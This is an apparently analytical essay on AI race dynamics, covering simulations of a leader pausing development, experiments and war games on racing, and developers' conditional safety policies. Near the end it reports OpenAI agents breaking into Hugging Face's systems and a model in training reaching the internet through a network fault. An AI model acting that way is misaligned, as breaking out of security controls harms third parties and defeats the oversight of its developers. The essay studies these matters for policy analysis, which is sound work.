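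This working paper has one author, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. The inputs are illustrative. The most important ones come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project chose numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. One of them is a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. The percentages below can show which assumptions matter and in which direction they move the results, but they are not forecasts.

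### Why catching up takes longer than the raw lead

Under Gan's rule, the follower's monthly speed is *a* + δ*G*, where *a* is what its own research adds, *G* is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 12 points and a raw lead of six months, *a* is 0.4 points and δ is 1.6/12, or 13.3%. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by

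0.4 + 0.133*G* = 0.133 × (*G* + 3).

The gap plus three points shrinks at a steady 13.3% a month. This sum starts at 15 and reaches 3 when the follower catches up, which takes ln 5/0.133, or about 12 months. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ, where δ is the monthly rate, *G* is the starting gap and *a*/δ is the number of points added to the gap (three here).

The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead depends only on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. A six-month raw lead gives six months of catch-up time if none of that progress comes from diffusion, about eight months if half does, and 12 months if four fifths does.

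The AI Futures Project guesses that the follower would take a year to catch up. For that to be true, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months, the low end of the group's range, and 58% if it is eight months, the high end. Anyone who counts on having a year before the follower catches up is therefore assuming that more than half of the follower's progress, and perhaps nearly all of it, comes from the leader.

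If that is wrong, a planned pause can last longer than the lead. Gan also calculates how long a follower takes to catch up when it is still six months behind but has more computing power and copies less. It takes about nine months if 61% of its progress comes from diffusion, and less than eight if 41% does. A leader that had planned to pause for a year would lose its lead three or four months before the pause ended.

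### What speed keeps a slowed leader ahead

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does. In the example, the leader must gain at least 0.4 points a month, a fifth of its normal speed. The follower can copy only what the leader has already done, so copying alone never takes it past the leader.

A leader can stay ahead and still lose some of its time in reserve, however. If the leader moves at one point a month, the gap settles at 4.5 points, where the follower also moves at one point a month. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to about seven and stays there. If the leader moves at 0.4 points a month, the gap shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it, and at 0.3 the follower overtakes after about 21 months.

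In the full simulation, both sides' research speeds up as computing power grows and as AI models do more of the work. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used, so the leader can match the follower with much less than 13% of the computing power it usually uses for research. Gan finds that the leader must use at least 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

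### How the simulation counts danger

The simulation covers what the AI Futures Project calls takeoff. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that beats the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there and covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in that second half.

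Half of the danger comes from having a capable system in use, and it accumulates with each month spent at a given capability level. The other half comes from training a stronger system, and it depends on how much capability rises, not how long that takes. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger at every later level. At the usual 5% of computing power, each month of research removes about 8% of all future danger.

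A slower leader therefore has more time to learn before it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks at that level. The follower runs the same risks and learns about safety half as fast.

The table gives the probability that either country's system causes a catastrophe while the follower races. The two middle columns split this total by whose system is responsible, and may not add up to it exactly because of rounding. The first three columns assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the final milestone. The last column assumes that both countries continue until they reach it.

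| What the leader does | Total | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems | Total if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety work | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety (25%), without slowing | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
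| Puts 5% into research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Puts 0.85% into research and 25% into safety throughout | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The 12-month pause does best when the first arrival ends the danger, even though the leader restarts just as the follower catches up. During the pause, the leader moves its computing power from capability research to safety, which more than doubles the rate of learning. By the end, it has removed almost 90% of the danger ahead of it. Its stock of chips has also quadrupled, which doubles its research speed, and by Gan's formulas it finishes about 11 months after restarting instead of 18.

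Nearly all of this benefit comes from the safety work. If the leader only serves customers during the pause, as in the AI Futures Project's stopgap proposal, the risk is 71%, not much better than racing, and the leader loses its lead. But the leader can cut the risk to 57% without slowing by moving computing power from customers to safety work. People who fear that safety work will reduce the lead may therefore be overlooking that some of the computing power for it could come from customers instead.

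### Why restraint late in the period backfires

In the simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk is worse than no restraint at all, even though it sounds more careful than a temporary pause. Under the ceiling, the leader goes at full speed until its systems become dangerous, then slows just enough to keep the monthly risk at the limit. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper that uses the same model without a rival, sets the limit at about 5% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. A leader at full speed reaches the limit after about 13 months.

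If the rule then delays the finish by a year, the leader spends about 17 months at the limit. At 5% a month, those months alone add up to a more than 50% chance of catastrophe. Leaving out the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk only from 75% to 65%.

The follower uses those 17 months to nearly catch up. In a full-speed race, it is still well short of the most dangerous levels when the leader finishes, so its systems account for only 13 points of the total. Under the ceiling, it gets close to the leader near the top of the range, where its poorer safety knowledge matters most, and its systems account for 47 points.

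A limit on the models that companies may use for AI research has a similar effect. Early in the period, weak models contribute little to research, so the limit hardly matters. Later, it removes most of the speed the newest models would have added. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models at least nine months old. In the companion paper, Gan sets the age at 21 months so that the rule delays the leader by a full year.

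A leader that gives fixed shares of its computing power to research and safety spreads the delay over the whole period. With 5% for research and 25% for safety, the leader needs about 33 months, but it learns much faster and its own systems contribute only 11 points of risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from the follower. When the leader cuts its research share to 0.85%, the follower's contribution rises to 64 points, because the follower has almost four years to build dangerous systems of its own.

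These comparisons use particular settings of each rule, not the best version of each. A much stricter ceiling might force the leader to do its safety work earlier and score better. The simulation is weaker evidence for any ranking of the rules than for the claim that a rule which binds only near the end can give a follower time at the worst moment.

### What if the first arrival does not end the danger?

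The drop from 80% to 29% depends on the first arrival also ending the danger from the other country, which Gan calls a substantive assumption. He suggests that the winner might do this with a "defensive intervention". The winner would have to stop or secure a nuclear-armed rival's programme, or have defences good enough to make it harmless.

Without this assumption, the leader's pause gives 94% and the full-speed race 99%. The pause still makes the leader's systems safer, but the follower later goes through the whole dangerous stretch learning about safety at half the leader's rate. The ranking of the rules also changes, and the best result in the table, 67%, comes from the slowest programme that keeps the leader ahead. When the leader moves slowly, the follower has less to copy, so it also advances slowly and has more time to learn about safety.

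If the assumption has an even chance of being true, simple averaging gives a total risk of about 62% with the pause and 90% without it. If the chance is one in ten, the figures are 88% and 97%. The pause helps in every case, but how much it helps depends on how likely the assumption is to be true, which no model of the months before the finish can determine.

The follower's safety work matters almost as much. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, the pause lowers the total to 62% even when both countries finish their systems, compared with 94% for a race. If it learns at half the rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety findings, the total is 47%. This supports Rendall and colleagues' advice to publish alignment research, because the loser's system is also dangerous in this scenario.

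The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the argument that restraint reassures a rival. The follower has most reason to fear a leader that could end its programme on the day the leader wins. If the follower knows the leader could do this, it may change its speed, which is fixed in the simulation.

### A slower takeoff

When the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, racing gives a catastrophe probability of 87%. The best unilateral pause lowers this to 49%, compared with 29% in the 18-month takeoff. That pause begins after 14.8 months instead of at the start. By then, the leader has covered less than a tenth of the capability range.

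A later pause is safer in the simulations, probably because computing power keeps growing while the leader waits to begin it. After a pause at the start, the leader would need about 26 more months to finish, with the follower close behind for much of that time. After a pause at month 14.8, it would need about 14. Little of the danger falls in the first 15 months of a slow takeoff, so the leader loses little by postponing the pause.

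Changing one assumption therefore overturns the advice to pause at the very beginning, but not the advice to pause before systems become highly capable.

### Slowing early or slowing late

The AI Futures Project supplied many of Gan's inputs but holds that slowing down is most valuable late in the race. It argues that going too fast is riskier at that stage, and that extra time is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It therefore prefers a risk limit enforced by independent assessors to fixed shares of computing power, which add most of their extra time while AI capabilities are still low. Gan's simulation ranks the two the other way round, at 97% for the risk limit and 41% for the fixed shares.

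The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which is where Gan's simulated pause starts. Some of its members think starting today would clearly help, while others think the effect would be neutral or slightly good. The project's main disagreement with Gan is about how to spread the slowdown after that milestone.

Part of the difference comes from how the model treats safety research. It assumes that a month of research is equally productive whether the available systems are weak or strong, and that what researchers learn from weak systems applies fully to strong ones. The companion paper relaxes both assumptions, but its simulations still have no rival. Under both assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start that puts the freed computing power into safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times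 as productive by the end, starting the pause at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end, the best start moves to month two, but waiting until then brings almost no gain.

Waiting clearly lowers the risk only when both changes apply. The best start is then month 9.2, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%. Even by then, the leader has covered less than a fifth of the capability range. But a threefold improvement is small compared with Kokotajlo's picture of a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. The test shows that modest gains from waiting don't justify it, and it doesn't evaluate his stronger claim.

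In the model, pausing late in the period is also dangerous, because half of the risk comes from having a capable system in use. Without a rival, an extra month of pause helps less as the leader advances, and from about month 16 of an 18-month takeoff it does more harm than good. The AI Futures Project assumes that a company could withdraw a system it caught misbehaving and wait for a fix, which the model does not allow. If a leader can do that, and the system does not prevent it, late pauses help more than Gan finds.

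The two also mean different things by a limit on risk. In the model, a leader can meet the limit only by slowing down and doing more safety research. The AI Futures Project expects companies to meet it in other ways too, such as choosing safer but less efficient designs, checking their AI systems more closely, and putting someone in charge of shutting down a suspicious one. It estimates that a good version of this rule would leave a 40% risk, with the United States still ahead of China. Gan applies that 40% instead to a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The model therefore assumes that an early pause works, based on a guess about a different policy.

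In Gan's favour, the AI Futures Project concedes that more time at low levels of capability might be good if defences against theft and copying are weak, as it thinks American companies' defences are.

### Pacing at home and what it does to China

In the later part of *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers whether domestic pacing would let China win and gives several reasons to pace anyway. China might follow suit because it also wants safe development. If it doesn't, the experience would help set up an international regime later. Since the United States is ahead, it can pace for a while and speed up again if Chinese dominance looks imminent.

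It would also adjust the limit on risk in response to China's actions. Regulators would start with the lowest risk that the United States could achieve alone, reciprocate if China adopted similar rules, and relax the limit if China accelerated. The group thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or perhaps decades.

The group also expects slowing at home to slow China, because China would have less to copy. Gan's formula gives an idea of how much. In the simple example, a follower that gains two points a month while the leader is advancing gains only about one a month once the leader has paused and the gap has closed to 4.5 points.

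The plan to speed up again also works in the simulation. A leader that restarts just as the follower catches up pulls ahead again, because the follower's own research is so slow. But this result follows from the assumed 12 months of catch-up time. A follower that relied less on copying would be harder to outpace, and a government would have to notice that before it lost its lead.

Reducing copying would help the leader more than most other measures. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion raises the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and lowers the risk after such a pause from 29% to 18%. If the follower's own research slows by a quarter instead, as tighter chip controls might achieve, the pause can last 13.5 months and the risk is 24%. He does not estimate what either measure would cost or whether governments could carry it out.

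### Racing among the leader's own companies

So far the leader has been a single developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces it with three competing companies and drops the foreign rival. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' future, but each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Each company also gains from arriving first, since a one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning the market against any one rival by 2.5.

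The three companies put 50% of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all of them to maximize their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% into research, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The contrast is large partly because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put 50% of their computing power into research.

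If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down as well, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The rivals slow down because a further head start is worth slightly less to them in this setting, not because they are reassured. With one competitor out of the race, each of the other two already has about an even chance of the prize. If the prize were small compared with the rest of a company's value, they would speed up instead.

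Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a smaller effect. If every company must put 25% of its computing power into safety, all three put the remaining 75% into research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%.

A foreign rival limits how much a common rule can slow companies down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that if companies devoted only 0.06% to research, a follower would overtake them after about 14 months. With safety work held at its usual 5%, the best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5%. The total risk is then 57%, including 33 percentage points from the follower, compared with 80% in a full-speed race. In this model, a domestic agreement that gives up much of the lead can reduce the danger, but by far less than if no one else were racing.

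### When both sides pause

A 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If the first arrival ends the danger, the risk falls from the 7% given earlier for a 24-month pause to 2.3% for a 36-month one. With the slower, 36-month takeoff, a 24-month mutual pause results in a 26% risk.

An agreement becomes harder to keep as it goes on, even if both sides obey it. The capability gap stays the same, but each country keeps adding chips, so a follower that secretly restarts would catch up sooner. It would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

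Gan adds a bargaining game to this. A country will cheat if it has a good enough chance of getting away with it, so more inspection is needed when the response time is shorter. Neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's invented values, a deal is worth having only while the response time is at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that at month 18.9.

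Halving the cost of inspection extends that date to month 31.8, and doubling it makes a deal impossible even at the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement is more valuable to each and the date extends to month 25.5. The response time shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that also kept both sides from adding chips would avoid this problem. Plan A's five-year pause would need a measure like this or much cheaper inspection.

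The dates depend on the assumption that being overtaken by the follower is a serious loss in itself. In the same simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to fear such cheating.

The game also assumes milder risks than the simulation. With the simulation's figures, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80% risk, and a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable until about six months of safety work had made a race less dangerous. At the baseline cost of inspection, the agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

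## Experiments and war games

The models make different predictions about how a follower responds when the leader slows down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took part in a simple race and were paid according to their results.

### A race between strangers

The 340 participants who finished the experiment were recruited online. Software paired them up, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

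Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the opponent did. But at the end of the race, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

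The cap made little difference. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when it was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a comparison planned in advance, the researchers found no difference between the two higher caps. Participants' taste for gambling, measured before the race, did not predict how they played. At the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

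Any lead at the end won the whole prize, which made shortcuts tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the cap is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, and their expected earnings rise to 99 points even with a 10% chance of a setback. The other gets fewer than nine points. These rules discourage restraint more than Fudenberg and Koh's model does, because in that model a small lead brings only a small advantage.

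It also means a leader can give up part of its lead without being worse off. Say the leader has chosen Unsafe in all five rounds and the follower in two, so the leader is a step and a half ahead. If the leader then plays Safe for two rounds while the follower plays Unsafe, the leader is still half a step ahead, and its risk of a setback has fallen from 90% to 64%.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

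The paper's title suggests that they do, but the evidence is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign anyone a lead. A gap opened only when one player chose Unsafe more often than the other, so the players in front tended to be those who were already more reckless. The analysis of race position was also exploratory, and the researchers turned to it after their planned comparisons found nothing.

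They estimated how each choice depended on the previous round and on the gap. In the simplest model that includes the gap, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the result was not significant at the usual level. The pattern in the title appears when the effect of the gap can vary with both players' previous choices, and it applies to pairs who both just played Safe. In those pairs, each step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is significant only in the model that also accounts for the player's opening move, and only barely (*p* = 0.048). For a player who just chose Unsafe, the same estimates imply that a lead slightly raises the odds of choosing it again.

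Taken at face value, the result for cautious pairs supports preserving a lead, but the effect is small. A leader with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 54% chance after losing half a step.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the laggards' behaviour to fear of falling behind, but the payoffs alone could explain it. A player who is sure to lose should choose Unsafe even without fear, because doing so earns an extra 1.4 points a round with no risk of a setback. A government that has fallen behind in AI would still be at risk from its own accidents.

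The experiment cannot show whether laggards give up, as the patent-race models predict, because progress cost nothing and nobody had a reason to stop. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests and tournaments and report that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize. They note that few of those experiments involved a race over many rounds, and cite Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as an exception.

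### Do people answer restraint with restraint?

The opponent's last move predicted a player's next choice better than the gap did. If a player who has just played Safe would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after its opponent also played Safe, that chance rises to about 65% if the opponent played Unsafe instead. Losing half a step changes the chance by only four points, so the result favours the view that a follower responds to how the leader behaves.

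The size of the effect depends on the method. Some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make partners look as if they were copying each other. The preregistered analysis accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the same player's chance rises only to 57%, and the result just misses significance (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one move on the next.

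A coalition's position also differs from that of these players, who started level, could not make promises, and saw exactly what each other had done in the last round. A follower watching a foreign AI programme sees much less.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models in place of people, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

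The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each cap on the winner's risk, for people and for the five models whose figures Pham and colleagues break down by cap. It also includes the prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, which is of the same kind as Han and colleagues'. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
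| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The evolutionary model predicts that danger will deter almost everyone once it is high enough, but people did not behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their data only by assuming that players hardly respond to earnings. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the prediction, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. Because both copies did the same thing, however, its races don't show how it would treat a rival ahead of it or behind it.

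GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but it hardly responded to its opponent. When Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The gap was the strongest predictor for GPT-5-nano, at 44%.

People also varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven typical patterns, and people produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. This variation matters because a coalition faces one particular follower rather than an average one. Some participants opened cautiously and others aggressively, and a policy that works against one kind may fail against the other.

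Pham and colleagues tested only the two small OpenAI models in races with more than two players, again against copies of themselves. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Risk-taking therefore did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, whereas it does in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues calculated. Pham and colleagues do not attribute their results to group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

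In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to respond to falling behind by taking more risks, choosing Unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% in last place. When the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63% in the lead and 50% in last place. This is probably because a player that often chooses Unsafe ends up in front, which also complicates the human data.

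It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In the models that played, changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Such a large effect from a few words of instruction would hide any effect of a narrower lead, so these simulated players are a poor substitute for people in a test of restraint.

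### What leaders did with their leads in war games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) summarize 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had eight to 12 players, in teams that represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, and at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

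Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their research effort, and they could keep either secret. When a team was ready to deploy its final system, the facilitator rolled dice to decide whether the system was safe, with the odds depending on earlier safety work. In almost all the games, the facilitator also offered that team the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

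The argument for saving a lead depends on the chance, *p*, that a leader will pause when the time comes. If the option to delay came up in 40 independent games, zero delays would be compatible with a true *p* of up to about 7%. At that rate, waiting beats stopping now only if a month of safety work done late is worth more than 14 months done early.

The games probably understate how willing a real leader would be to stop. Teams often reached the final system on the last turn, when caution could no longer benefit them, and they had formal victory conditions to meet. On the other hand, many players were well informed and concerned about the risks of AI, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where such concerns are common. Players on company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners at the end.

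Some teams paused before anyone had built a system with general abilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these games frequently ended better because there was time to check that systems were safe. That favours restraint well before the race ends. But the facilitators designed the game and decided what a pause achieved, so the better endings partly reflect their own beliefs. They also concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

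A lead did not reliably give the leader more time either. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, usually with cyber operations but sometimes with military force. Katzke and Futerman expect a frightened follower that cannot catch up to do the same. Theft was even more common, and teams that had led for most of a game often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their models or methods.

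### How agreements fared

Only a few of the games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated.

Teams that began to negotiate only when the final system was close usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept, and hasty deals often ended in cheating and then conflict. The best results came from games in which the players recognized the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. After American elections, a new president from the other party often dropped what the previous one had promised.

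After running the games, the facilitators came to believe that an agreement should also guarantee each government's survival if the other wins. Without that guarantee, the side that was behind often saw the leader's success as a threat to its existence. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the guarantee would lower the follower's hostility. The games cannot confirm this effect, because nobody ran the same scenario with and without the guarantee.

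The evidence comes mainly from the memories of three people who created the game, ran it and wrote about it. They had filled in a standard record for 17 of the 43 games. Most of the people playing Chinese leaders were from Europe or the United States, so the finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States mainly shows how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. The game also assumes that companies will race ahead unless governments act early, so frequent races in the game are not independent evidence that races will be common in reality.

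### Testing the lead and the commitment together

None of these three studies varied both the size of the lead and whether the leader could bind itself. Fernández Domingos and Han would like to see commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns added in future work. Their game would need only modest changes to include these.

The software could give one player in each pair a head start of one or three steps, chosen at random. In half of the pairs it would also commit the leader to choosing Safe for the first four rounds, and tell the follower so. A follower that chose Unsafe in all four rounds would gain two steps. It would still trail a leader that began three steps ahead but overtake one that began one step ahead.

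If people who want to preserve the lead are right, followers should treat the leader's commitment as a chance to catch up, and leaders should cut more corners once it expires than leaders who never made one. If restraint calms a race, followers should choose Safe more often when the leader has made a commitment than when an equally distant leader has not. Both could happen at once, so the main result should be the total chance of a disaster. A disaster would have to hurt both players, whoever caused it, and Safe rounds should represent safety research by making later Unsafe rounds less dangerous. Otherwise the leader would benefit too little from giving up its lead.

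Such a test would cost less than £8,000 at the original rates of pay. In the original experiment, the lowest cap raised the share of Unsafe choices by about eight percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size between any two of the four groups would take roughly 140 pairs per group, or about 1,100 people in total. Another version could vary how much the loser receives, to see whether a commitment matters more when losing is worse.

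A war game with officials would resemble a race between governments more closely than an experiment in which strangers play for a few pounds. Facilitators could give the leader the same starting lead in every game and require it to pause in a randomly chosen half. But each game takes hours and yields a single outcome. Even 43 games, split about evenly between the two conditions, would reveal only a very large effect, such as a rise in attacks on the leader from half of the games to nine in ten.

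## What developers and governments did when someone slowed down, 2025–2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their work while competitors continued theirs. Both companies and Google had already written down how much their caution would depend on what competitors did.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits the promise.

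The commitments that replaced it apply only to "highly capable" models. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that means a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a comparable cost, or one that has plausibly helped double the speed of AI progress. If only Anthropic has such a model, it will delay development and release for safety reasons "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The table lists Anthropic's promises in each situation.

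| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
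| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing specific, though it would strongly consider a pause |

The last row describes a follower that stays outside an agreement, takes fewer precautions and catches up. If a coalition's restraint let such a follower draw close, Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse. If the follower instead joined the agreement and could show that its safeguards worked, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched them, even if it had no lead.

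The first row may seldom apply. The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Dario Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in that position will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger burdensome measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an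 incentive not to admit it. Any coalition that wants thresholds to trigger a halt would face the same difficulty.

One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. A rival could reasonably consider this change when deciding whether to trust a company's next promise, since the original lasted less than two and a half years.

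The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, regardless of which company is ahead. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

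The reasoning behind this rule fits misuse better than loss of control. A would-be cyberattacker can go to a less careful company, so stricter safeguards at OpenAI prevent fewer attacks. But a rival's uncontrollable system does not make OpenAI's own any less dangerous, and two such systems give two chances of a catastrophe. The rule covers every category of risk OpenAI tracks, including AI that improves itself. Its condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing safeguards in that category, though OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the rule may change.

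Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when Google judges whether a model's potential for misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It does not consider these factors when it judges the safeguards on models that could automate AI research, although in both cases it may compare its security against theft with that of others. Google also warns that some precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations take similar ones. It requires such safeguards before a public release, and before risky internal use of models that could automate research, but not as a condition for further development.

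An outsider could therefore weaken precautions inside a coalition without overtaking anyone. If it released a capable model with few safeguards, OpenAI and Google could then accept more risk of misuse from their own models.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI halted training twice after its AI agents got past security controls. The first halt came in July, when agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a network fault.

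After the first incident, OpenAI immediately halted research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use online tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It then restarted each kind of work separately as it met stricter rules. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task, on the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

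A second reason, besides the break-in, was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber ability in the company's framework. The large run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at that level and described the safeguards for its release.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, so the pause was closer to one used for safety research than to one in which the chips only serve customers. It was also much shorter than the 12 months in Gan's simulation.

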